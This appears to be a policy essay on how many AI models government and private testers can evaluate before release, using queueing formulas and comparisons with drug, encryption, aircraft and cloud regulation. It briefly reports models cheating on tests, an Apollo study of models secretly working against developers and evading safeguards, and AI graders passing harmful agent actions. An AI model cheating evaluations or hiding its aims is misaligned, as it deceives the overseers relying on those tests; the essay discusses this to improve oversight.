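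Developers' safety teams also need time to interpret the results before release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how long these teams had, because some past releases left them only hours or days. A tester with a full four-week window can still deliver the findings just before launch. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also have to approve METR's work before publication, which leaves less time for testing if the report is to appear on release day.

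A staged release can add testing time while some users already have access to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government its plans and the model's abilities before giving the first partners access on 26 June. General release followed 13 days later, after what OpenAI called its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Thirteen days is less than half the time the EU code suggests, but the partners were already using the model, so the delay burdened OpenAI less than a complete hold would have.

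### Running a test and building one

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which had taken five months to make, the first time AISI used it. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The "just over five hours" in many headlines was the fastest of 12 successful runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut short the twelfth. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

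The test had other limitations besides the disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked recent software updates. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI will correct this error in the next version but still regards the result as a minimum.

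The median run took less than a day, but building the test took about 150 days. The code allows 20 business days for testing, including design. That is enough time to adapt an existing test and run it many times, but far too little to build one like Zero Energy.

Testers can shorten the running time by using more computers. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra would take about three weeks one after another, or a few days in parallel. In one 2026 exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. Adding specialists is harder than adding computers. They have to check the records for cheating and work out whether the model or the test caused a failure, and they also build the next test.

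They will need it soon, because a test can't measure further improvement once a model solves all of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two of the sets of individual hacking tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%, so those tasks can't show how much better the next model is. Zero Energy may remain useful a little longer for weaker models. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI began a replacement on the day Astra solved Zero Energy, it would finish at about the time anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Astra.

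### Twelve releases, five of them close together

The number of models matters as much as the time each one takes. Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least twelve frontier models, if versions with the same weights count as one:

- February: Claude Opus 4.6
- April and May: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5
- June and July: Claude Fable 5 with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5
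- September to mid-October: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, another OpenAI model and Gemini 4 Argon
- November: GPT-6.2 Astra

Five of the twelve launches came within about six weeks, two of them on the same day, 22 September. Competitors have reason to respond to each other's launches with their own, so such clustering may be typical.

This count is a minimum. AISI also tested three Chinese open-weight models in that period, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. With every smaller update and the models from Meta, xAI and others, the total would probably be two dozen or more. Lawmakers would have to specify which of these releases need review. Under Gottheimer's bill, the number of reviews would depend heavily on how officials interpreted "substantial modifications".

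Private testers don't cover nearly that many. The list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* contains nine evaluations dated 2025 but only two between December 2025 and late September 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The list omits some of METR's work, such as its examination of Mythos 5. The US centre has done more, completing about 23 evaluations a year if the 40-odd it had done by May 2026 all took place after its first agreements in August 2024. Some of these were of models that were already public, and they probably varied a lot in depth.

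### How many tests run at once

A simple rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much testing capacity a given number of releases requires. Little's law, named after the American researcher John Little, who proved it in 1961, states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For AI models:

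models under test = models arriving per day × days per test

Suppose that 24 models a year need a test and each test takes 30 days, the limit under Executive Order 14409. Then an average of 24 ÷ 365 × 30 = 1.97 models are under test. This calculation uses Little's law, which holds however irregularly the models arrive, as long as the backlog doesn't grow forever. If a test team examines one model at a time from start to finish, one team could never keep up, and two could only just do so.

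The same law applies to building tests. If the institute needed three new tests a year as demanding as Zero Energy, and each took five months to build, it would have an average of 1.25 under construction. It would need at least two teams to build them, separate from the staff who run tests. If the same staff did both, the queue of models would grow while they built.

### How long a model waits

Little's law doesn't show how long a model waits for a free team. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out a formula for this in the early twentieth century, when he was studying telephone exchanges. Let *a* be the average number of models under test, here 1.97, and *c* the number of teams. The chance *C* that a new model finds every team busy is

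C = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The mean wait before a test starts is then

mean wait = C × days per test ÷ (c − a)

With three teams, T is (1.97³ ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ (3 − 1.97), or about 3.74. The other terms, 1 + 1.97 + 1.95, add up to 4.92, so C is 3.74 ÷ 8.65, or 43%. The mean wait is 0.43 × 30 ÷ 1.03, or 12.6 days if only the final result is rounded. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Its last column uses a variant of the formula in which the same 24 models arrive two at a time.

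| Teams | Days per test | Share of time teams are busy | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Mean wait if models arrive in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 99% | 98% | About 1,070 days | About 1,620 days |
| 3 | 30 | 66% | 43% | 12.6 days | 23.8 days |
| 4 | 30 | 49% | 17% | 2.5 days | 6.2 days |
| 2 | 15 | 49% | 33% | 4.8 days | 10.2 days |

At 30 days per test, two teams can finish 24.3 tests a year, only a third of a test more than they need to. If they fall one model behind, they need about three years to catch up, and by then more delays will have occurred. The 1,070-day wait is the average that the queue would approach over a very long time, and no developer would wait that long. In practice, the queue never reaches a stable length.

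A third team removes nearly all of the wait, and a fourth saves only ten more days. With three teams, each would be idle a third of the time. This would look wasteful in a budget, but the teams need idle time to absorb the next few models. If an agency cut its staff until everyone was always busy, a queue would form.

Shorter tests help developers more than extra teams do. Four teams running 30-day tests are as busy as two running 15-day tests, but a model spends 32.5 days in the first system and 19.8 in the second, including the wait. A 15-day test may not be good enough, though, since by Charnock and colleagues' account it would find mostly obvious weaknesses. Longer reviews need more teams. If every review took the full 60 days allowed by Gottheimer's bill, about four models would be under test at once, and the mean wait would be 30 days with five teams and 8 days with six.

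Small errors in forecasting the number of models matter most when teams have little time to spare. With two teams and 30-day tests, the mean wait is under 10 days for 12 models a year, 62 days for 20 and about 1,070 days for 24. An agency that planned for the twelve releases listed above could develop a permanent backlog if it then had to review every substantial update as well.

### When the formula is wrong

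Erlang's formula assumes that models arrive at random and independently. It also assumes that test lengths vary widely, with many short tests and a few very long ones, that any team can test any model, and that models wait in order of arrival without dropping out. Real testing breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. Some of these departures make the formula overestimate waits, and others make it underestimate them.

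If every test took exactly 30 days, waits would be roughly half as long, and with three teams a model would wait between six and seven days. A fixed deadline has some of this effect because it cuts off the longest tests. With two teams, though, the mean wait would still exceed 500 days.

Waits are longer when models arrive in bunches, as the last column of the table shows. With three teams, the wait nearly doubles when models arrive in pairs, even though the yearly number of models is the same. An agency with plenty of capacity over the year can still have a queue in one month. Suppose five models arrived a week apart, somewhat as in September and October 2026, and two free teams gave each a 30-day test. The first two models would start at once, the next two would each wait 16 days, and the last would wait 32. These waits would occur even if the two teams had only twelve models to test all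 year and were idle half the time. A third team would cut the longest wait to nine days.

The assumption that any team can test any model is probably the least accurate. GPT-5 had nine outside testers, each with its own speciality, including biological risk for SecureBio and deception for Apollo. If a law required all such tests, the release date would depend on the slowest or busiest specialist, because a spare hacking team, for example, couldn't take over biological tests.

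Dividing the work among separate testers also lengthens the queue. If three teams each served only their own group of developers, and each group submitted eight models a year, the mean wait would be 58 days instead of 12.6, because one team could be idle while models queued for another. A regulatory market, in which developers choose their tester, works like one shared queue only if developers can switch quickly to a free tester. Switching takes time because the new tester has to learn the developer's systems and agree on confidentiality terms. A government agency with the same three teams would be faster if it didn't assign each team to particular companies.

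### What happens instead of waiting

Hardly anyone has waited in a queue for an AI test, because developers release their models whether or not the testers have finished. The shortage of testers instead leads to short test windows and models that no outsider examines. Apollo's three days with Astra may partly reflect OpenAI's schedule rather than a lack of staff at Apollo, so we can't tell from test windows alone how many testers are missing. If models needed approval before release and reviewers had no deadline, developers would have to wait. They would then notice the shortage and probably press for more reviewers or weaker rules.

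Deemed clearance, which lets a developer release a model if the review misses its deadline, turns a queue into unreviewed releases. Under the 60-day limit in Gottheimer's bill, a 30-day test that starts after day 30 can't finish in time. By Erlang's formula, about 15% of models, or nearly four of 24 a year, would wait more than 30 days with three teams, and 2% would with four. Both figures would be higher if submissions were bunched together. A developer that expected an unfavourable review could also exploit the delay by submitting its model just after several competitors had submitted theirs.

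## Do deadlines, fees and outside laboratories speed up approval?

Regulators of other products have also run short of reviewers and have tried most of the remedies now proposed for AI. US drug regulators charge applicants a fee and promise a decision by a set date. Private laboratories test encryption products before a small government office approves them. Aircraft makers check much of their own work under government supervision, and cloud service providers have begun to submit evidence that software can check.

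### Medicines: what the fees bought

Before 1992, American companies often waited two years or more for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new medicine. The agency had too few reviewers, and Congress wouldn't pay for more. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay the FDA to review their applications. In return, the agency promised that by 1997 it would decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. The fee for a full application started at $100,000 and had reached about $4.3 million by 2025. To keep the fees from replacing the FDA's existing budget, Congress let the agency collect them only if it also spent a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews.

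The average FDA drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress's audit office found in 2002 that the median for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14 since 1993. These times are longer than the FDA's targets because the agency can also meet a target by sending the company a list of faults instead of approving the drug, and a new review period starts when the company resubmits.

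Fees and targets arrived together, so the totals don't show which of them helped. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2003 that reviews sped up as the FDA's staff grew, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. Fees therefore seem to have worked because they paid for more reviewers, and a deadline without money would probably have done much less.

Faster approval saved lives, because patients got useful drugs sooner. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the Act had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than 56,000 years. The audit office found only a small rise in safety withdrawals, from 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the Act to 3.5% in the eight years after.

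A similar fee could pay for AI testing on a scale that Congress has never funded. If developers paid the same fee as drug companies for each of 24 models a year, the total would be about $103 million, ten times the US centre's budget. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics of the drug fees feared the FDA would depend too much on the companies it regulates. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, but three or four developers would pay most of an AI fee, and each could threaten to lobby against it whenever it came up for renewal. The FDA's fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates the next set of targets with the industry. Congress could reduce the danger by setting an AI fee in permanent law and giving developers no part in choosing the reviewer's targets.

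### Approvals just before the deadline

Congress shortened the target for reviewing standard drugs to ten months in 1997. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used approval times for new drugs going back to 1950 to study whether the deadlines had affected safety.

They first estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, before and after the Act. After 1992, approvals bunched together in the last weeks before the deadline. "Many drugs are approved right up against the deadline", Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008). The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

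| Later problem | Odds, relative to drugs approved at other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because few drugs are withdrawn. The data are consistent with anything from a one-third increase in the odds of withdrawal to a 25-fold increase. A company may also stop selling a tablet for commercial reasons, so the last row is the weakest evidence about safety.

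FDA officials disputed the study in the same journal that July, arguing that it contained errors about individual drugs and that the agency's own records didn't support the conclusion. The researchers corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

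These findings don't prove that haste caused the problems, because the FDA didn't assign drugs to early or late approval at random, and drugs with doubtful results naturally take longer to review. However, difficult drugs also run past the deadline, and the comparison group included those drugs. Research on unofficial deadlines also suggests that haste plays a part. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in 2021 that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects. There is no reason for difficult cases to come due just before Christmas, so a likelier explanation is that reviewers want to finish pending work.

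This suggests that an AI review that finishes on time may still have been rushed. A tester with ten days left and three weeks of work will cut something. They will probably keep the automated tests, which quickly produce a number for the file, and are more likely to drop the search for new jailbreaks or the repeat of a strange result. Yet the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that checking again can reverse the first conclusion. Officials could detect such rushing by publishing when each review ended and comparing the faults later found in models cleared early and late. With about two dozen models a year, they would need several years to see a pattern.

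### When silence counts as permission

No law forces the FDA to meet its targets, as KFF Health News notes, and a company whose review runs late must keep waiting. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the review ran late. NSA reviewers would therefore face more pressure than the FDA reviewers Carpenter studied.

The United States used to have deemed clearance for medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, and the agency could extend the period to 180 days. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was poor. She had no proof of danger, so for over a year she repeatedly declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the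 review period each time. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance and required FDA approval for each new drug.

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market because the law let her restart its 60-day review by declaring the application incomplete. Gottheimer's bill allows at most 60 days in all. The regulations under the bill would have to settle whether the NSA could also declare a submission incomplete and start again. If it could, a cautious official could delay a model for as long as Kelsey delayed thalidomide, and developers would lose the certainty that makes the bill tolerable to them. If it couldn't, an official with strong suspicions but no proof would have to allow the release.

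Officials can also escape a deadline by agreement with the applicant. The Clean Water Act gives American states up to a year to decide whether a project such as a dam meets their water standards, and a state that takes longer loses the right to decide. Some states asked companies to withdraw their applications each year and submit them again. This went on for more than a decade with dams on the Klamath River, in Oregon and California, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the states had lost that right. The NSA could make the same request of an AI developer, and after the June 2026 export letter, few developers would feel free to refuse.

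An applicant can exploit the deadline too, without breaking any rule. It can hand over 50,000 pages on the first day with the important ones near the end. It can answer each question on the last permitted day, or cap reviewers' queries so low that they can't finish. It can replace the model with a slightly different version in week five, so the early results no longer quite apply. The NSA would find it hard to prove that any of these was deliberate.

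Better drafting could prevent most of these tricks. The FDA has up to 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to review one that isn't. An AI law could provide a similar but shorter check, perhaps five days, and pause the review deadline whenever the developer owed an answer. If a review ran late, the law might let the developer release the model to selected partners while the tests continued, but not publish the weights. Congress could also require the NSA to publish the number of models released without a finished review, so that underfunding would at least be visible.

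Even a well-drafted deadline would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a similar proposal involving the US centre. Gottheimer called for more government resources on 17 November, but according to MeriTalk he meant for CISA, which helps to defend computer networks and wouldn't carry out the reviews. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million to fill critical jobs at CISA.

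### Encryption products: private laboratories and a public queue

Federal agencies may protect sensitive data only with encryption products that the government has validated. NIST and its Canadian partner agency set up the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995. A manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the product against a published standard and writes a report. A small team of government reviewers reads the report, sends questions to the laboratory and issues the certificate.

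Laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 products they tested, and documentation errors in almost all of them, according to NIST's early figures. The manufacturers corrected these before receiving certificates.

But the laboratories didn't remove the bottleneck, because the government team still had to review every report. In the mid-2010s, a report typically waited a few months. The wait grew after 2020, when a new version of the standard replaced the old one. Manufacturers hurried to submit products before the old version closed to new applications in 2022, and reviewers then worked through the backlog while learning the new rules. By 2023 and 2024, consulting firms were telling manufacturers to expect more than a year in the queue, on top of laboratory time. At roughly 250 certificates a year, an 18-month wait corresponds to about 375 products in line, by Little's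 law.

In 2024 NIST responded with interim certificates, which involve a lighter government review and last two years instead of five. This is a sensible way to clear a backlog, but it relies more on laboratories that manufacturers choose and pay, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

NIST has had more success with automation, though only for part of the work. Since 2020, manufacturers have checked their encryption algorithms through a NIST server, which sends inputs to the product and compares its answers with the correct ones. Each input has one right answer, so nobody has to review the results. The rest of the evaluation covers matters such as how a product stores its keys and who can access them, and people still judge most of it from documents. Since about 2022, NIST has been working with manufacturers and laboratories to put that evidence into a form that software can sort and partly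 check.

A certificate applies to one exact version of a product, so a manufacturer can repair a flaw quickly, but the repaired version isn't certified. A government customer has to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. AI developers would often face this problem. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter against the Amazon jailbreak within weeks, and it would have had a reason to keep the old one if the change had meant losing a clearance. An approval rule should therefore let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards.

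A queue may be less of a threat for AI than for encryption. If an official needed two weeks to check a private tester's report on a frontier model, 24 reports would take 48 weeks, about one working year. Two or three qualified officials could keep up, as long as the law covered only frontier models. If it also covered the thousands of products built on them, the government would create a larger queue than the one for encryption.

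### Aircraft: letting the maker check itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the work on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has run a unit of these employees, whose salaries it pays. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

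Delegation usually grows during a project, as the FAA hands over work it considers routine. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Nobody can say how long the work would have taken without delegation, because the FAA didn't have the staff to do all of it.

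Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the safety analysis it gave the FAA still contained the smaller figure, according to The Seattle Times. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about the software to judge it properly.

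The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, described the conflict of interest inside Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A rule already prohibited interfering with these employees, but it did little to protect engineers whose promotions depended on Boeing.

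Delegation lost Boeing far more time than it saved. American authorities grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and a law of December 2020 gave the FAA direct say over which of a manufacturer's employees may act on its behalf. The FAA later took back some routine approvals, and began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

Outside testers of AI models sometimes rely on the developer's own results, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a maker's outdated description. Its flight-control software, MCAS, became stronger between Boeing's analysis and the first flight with passengers. An AI model can likewise gain new tools or further training between its review and its release. A review law could require the developer to list every change made since the review and to certify, on the day of release, that the model is otherwise the one officials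 examined. Officials could then check the changes that affect dangerous abilities.

Under the FAA's arrangement, Boeing's employees worked for the regulator while Boeing paid them. Embedded evaluators are instead outsiders who work inside the developer, and Anthropic plans to offer them desks, access badges and company laptops. Their careers don't depend on the developer in the same way, provided someone else pays their salaries and the developer can't choose their replacements. But they know less about the product than the engineers who built it. Congress could let embedded evaluators report directly to the NSA or the US centre, and protect any developer employee who tells them about a change the company hasn't reported.

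### Cloud services: evidence that a machine can check

A company that wants to sell cloud computing to the US government must usually get authorisation through FedRAMP, the federal scheme on which Liu based her plan for outside assessors. Under the traditional procedure, the company had to find an agency to sponsor it, document more than 300 security measures for a service of medium sensitivity, hire an accredited assessor and wait for officials to read the file. This often took more than a year, and much of the evidence was out of date by the end because cloud companies change their systems every day.

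In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. The company no longer needs a sponsor. It shows that it meets a list of key security indicators, such as requiring a second proof of identity for every employee login, instead of describing each measure in prose. Software reads the settings directly and repeats the check after authorisation, so officials can see when something changes. The assessor examines whether the automated checks measure what the company claims. In the pilot for low-sensitivity services, FedRAMP received 26 submissions and had authorised about a dozen by late summer 2025. It then began a second pilot for medium-sensitivity services.

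The most impressive figures come from the old procedure. The agency said in summer 2025 that it had authorised 114 services in under ten months, more than twice as many as in the whole previous year, and that the average wait had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP achieved this mainly by cutting back its own review of files that a sponsor and an assessor had already examined. That removed duplicated work, but also the check most independent of the seller. It will take several years of data on security breaches to show whether the faster procedure lets more weak services through.

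Automated checks of this kind would suit AI safety measures that are controlled by settings. Software can confirm that a developer's filters are switched on, that its test environments have no internet connection and that only named employees can copy the weights. A reviewer could repeat these checks every hour instead of once a year. They can't establish whether a model would help someone make a virus more infectious, because no setting shows that.

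FedRAMP also illustrates how hard it is to reject a product that customers already use. ProPublica reported in 2026 that reviewers had spent years trying to get adequate security documents for a Microsoft cloud service designed for sensitive government data. They never got enough to be confident in the service, but agencies were allowed to use it during the review. By the end of 2024, so much of the government depended on it that FedRAMP authorised it anyway. An AI developer that releases its model on day 61 under Gottheimer's bill would gain the same advantage. If the NSA finished its tests a month later and found something alarming, it would be asking the government to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using.

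## Can AI models be tested sooner, in part or by machine?

AI models differ from medicines and airliners in ways that could shorten a review. A developer can copy a model exactly, lend out an unfinished version, run the same test on it a thousand times overnight and release it to a hundred customers before everyone else. Testers have begun to use all of these methods, but each has a drawback, often that testers are less certain they examined the model the public gets.

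### Fewer models to test

The simplest way to avoid a queue is to review fewer models. A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to apply, because developers can calculate the number of operations before training begins, which lets reviewers plan months ahead. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a model that matched last year's most dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computation would fall below the threshold. A revenue threshold exempts small firms but does not measure danger at all.

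The ability threshold in Executive Order 14409 tracks danger more closely, but officials have to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. That saves time only if the screening test is short. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA, the French evaluation institute, recommends that testers with few resources start with lightweight tests and go deeper only if they pick up a signal. Suppose a three-day screening test sent 8 of 24 models a year on to a full 30-day review. Each model would then take a team 13 days on average. By Erlang's formula, two teams could keep the mean wait to about three days instead of falling years behind.

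A quick test finds less than a thorough one, and a model's score shows only the minimum it can do. The screening threshold therefore has to be well below the level that worries officials, so more models go to full review and screening saves less.

Reviewers also need a rule for when an update counts as a new model. Under the EU's guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, any change the original developer makes after the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines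 for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for the most advanced models as a third of 10²⁵ operations.

This works in the EU because the developer's duties continue for the model's whole life. It would work badly in an approval rule that covered only new models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's Zero Energy network in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and OpenAI released it less than three months later. If both came from the same pre-training run, the EU definition would make them one model, and the more dangerous version would need no review under such a rule. A better rule would have the developer repeat a fixed set of automated tests after every update and require a full review if any score rose by more than an agreed amount, though it would still miss new abilities that the tests don't cover.

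### Change plans agreed in advance

Manufacturers of medical software that uses AI want to retrain it as new data arrive, but a full application for every change would overwhelm both them and the regulator. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application, so that the FDA reviews the two together. The plan sets out the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

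A company whose software looks for fractures in X-rays could, for example, plan to retrain it every six months on images from more hospitals, and promise not to release a version that, on a fixed set of images, misses more fractures than the previous one. A version that also looked for tumours would be a different product.

An AI developer could use such a plan for its safeguards. It might promise that each new filter would block at least as many known jailbreaks as the old one, and prove it with a test that officials had approved. Anthropic could have introduced its June filter this way without losing a clearance. New abilities are much harder to cover because a developer can't list in advance what the next round of training will add. A frontier model also has thousands of uses, whereas fracture software has one use and one error rate. Little public evidence yet shows how much time the FDA's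 plans save or whether devices changed under them have stayed safe.

### Tests during training

If testers can work on checkpoints, they can do most of the review before the model is finished. For example, if a full test takes 30 days and testers do 25 days of the work on checkpoints, they would delay the release by only the five days needed to confirm their earlier results on the final version.

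Jake Taylor helped to set up the US centre and now runs an AI company. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares testing during development to chip manufacturing. A chipmaker that measures a wafer after each step learns which step to fix, while a test at the end of the line shows only that the wafer failed. Taylor thinks the centre's founders got "placement" wrong and should have put its testers inside the developers' laboratories. They had neither the money nor the access to do so.

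OpenAI offered some of that access in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. The reports are still to come, so there is no evidence yet that the arrangement shortens the work left at the end.

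The main risk of testing early is that the released model differs from the one the testers saw. Late training often changes what a model refuses and how it behaves, so early results on safeguards go out of date quickly. Capabilities can also improve late in training, especially during reinforcement learning. There is little public evidence of how large these differences usually are, but developers could provide it with little extra work by running the same tests on the last checkpoint outsiders examined and on the released model, and publishing both sets of scores.

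Early results also let the developer keep training the model until it passes, which is useful only if the training removes the danger rather than just teaching the model to pass that test. Testers should therefore hold back some tests for the final version. Those tests have to be thorough enough to overturn the earlier findings, which limits how short the final round of testing can be.

### Shared software and standing test sets

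Every automated test needs software to give tasks to the model, run its tools, record its answers and score them. With Inspect, AISI's open-source package, testers don't have to rewrite this software for each model. Inspect also comes with many public tests ready to run, as does Moonshot, which Singapore's institute uses. This saves testers time on setup and debugging, but there are no good published figures for how much.

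*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements of what testers can leave out, taken from a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes. In its cybersecurity part, the British, EU and Australian teams gave two open-source models 119 hacking tasks and normally let each model try each task ten times. The uncertainty in the results shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the teams could have halved the runs with little loss of precision. A single attempt would have been too few, because about half the tasks in the easier of the two sets produced both successes and failures.

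In the joint exercise, raising the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, beyond a million per attempt brought almost no further successes. AISI and Irregular found that recent models kept improving with higher limits. The results differ probably because the two models in the joint exercise were too weak to use the extra computation. A tester who limited a frontier model to a million tokens per attempt would underestimate its abilities.

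A standing test set saves more time because it is ready before the model arrives. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 sets of tests for frontier models, 12 of which it developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the tracker's first results on cheating, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI cheated in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases. The company says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps control of the findings, though it also runs private evaluations for AI developers.

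Computing costs seldom prevent testers from repeating such tests. *ShellBench* (2026), which measures how well models handle everyday computer tasks, puts GPT-6 Astra's token cost at about $1.10 per attempt. A thousand attempts would cost about $1,100, excluding grading.

Taylor wants the US centre to publish a tier of its tests alongside the classified ones. He answers the worry that this would help adversaries by noting that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public. I don't find the comparison convincing, because an encryption algorithm can be public as long as its key is secret. A published test has no such secret, and a developer can train a model on its questions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute favours publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding jailbreaks and dangerous material about weapons or hacking.

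### AI systems that write and grade tests

AI can also produce the test material. For *APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests how safely AI agents behave in shared workspaces, AI tools created attack files and safety settings for an existing set of tasks, and people inspected representative samples. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automated both scenario writing and grading to test 12 models. In one part of the work, covering 2,688 runs, the models that behaved more safely also completed more of their legitimate tasks. No team of people could write and grade that much quickly, but the finding depends on how accurately the AI models graded the results.

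Automating the grading saves more time, because a person may need an hour to read the record of a long task. Three studies give an idea of the error in automated grading. In *AgenticEval* (2025), a system in which AI agents build safety tests from official rules, people checked the automated grader. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with human ones in nine languages. *ShellBench* ran its automated grader on the same work repeatedly.

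| Source | What the AI graded | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenticEval* | Answers to safety tests based on US and EU rules | Disagreed with people in 9% and 12% of cases |
| Seah and colleagues | Records of agents handling fraud and private data | Disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases for one grader and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language |
| *ShellBench* | 40 unchanged pieces of work, several times each | Gave six of them (15%) both a pass and a fail |

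The AI graders' errors in the joint exercise usually favoured the tested model. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. In other cases an agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, while some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. Human graders also disagreed with each other, so part of the gap between human and AI graders reflects unclear rules.

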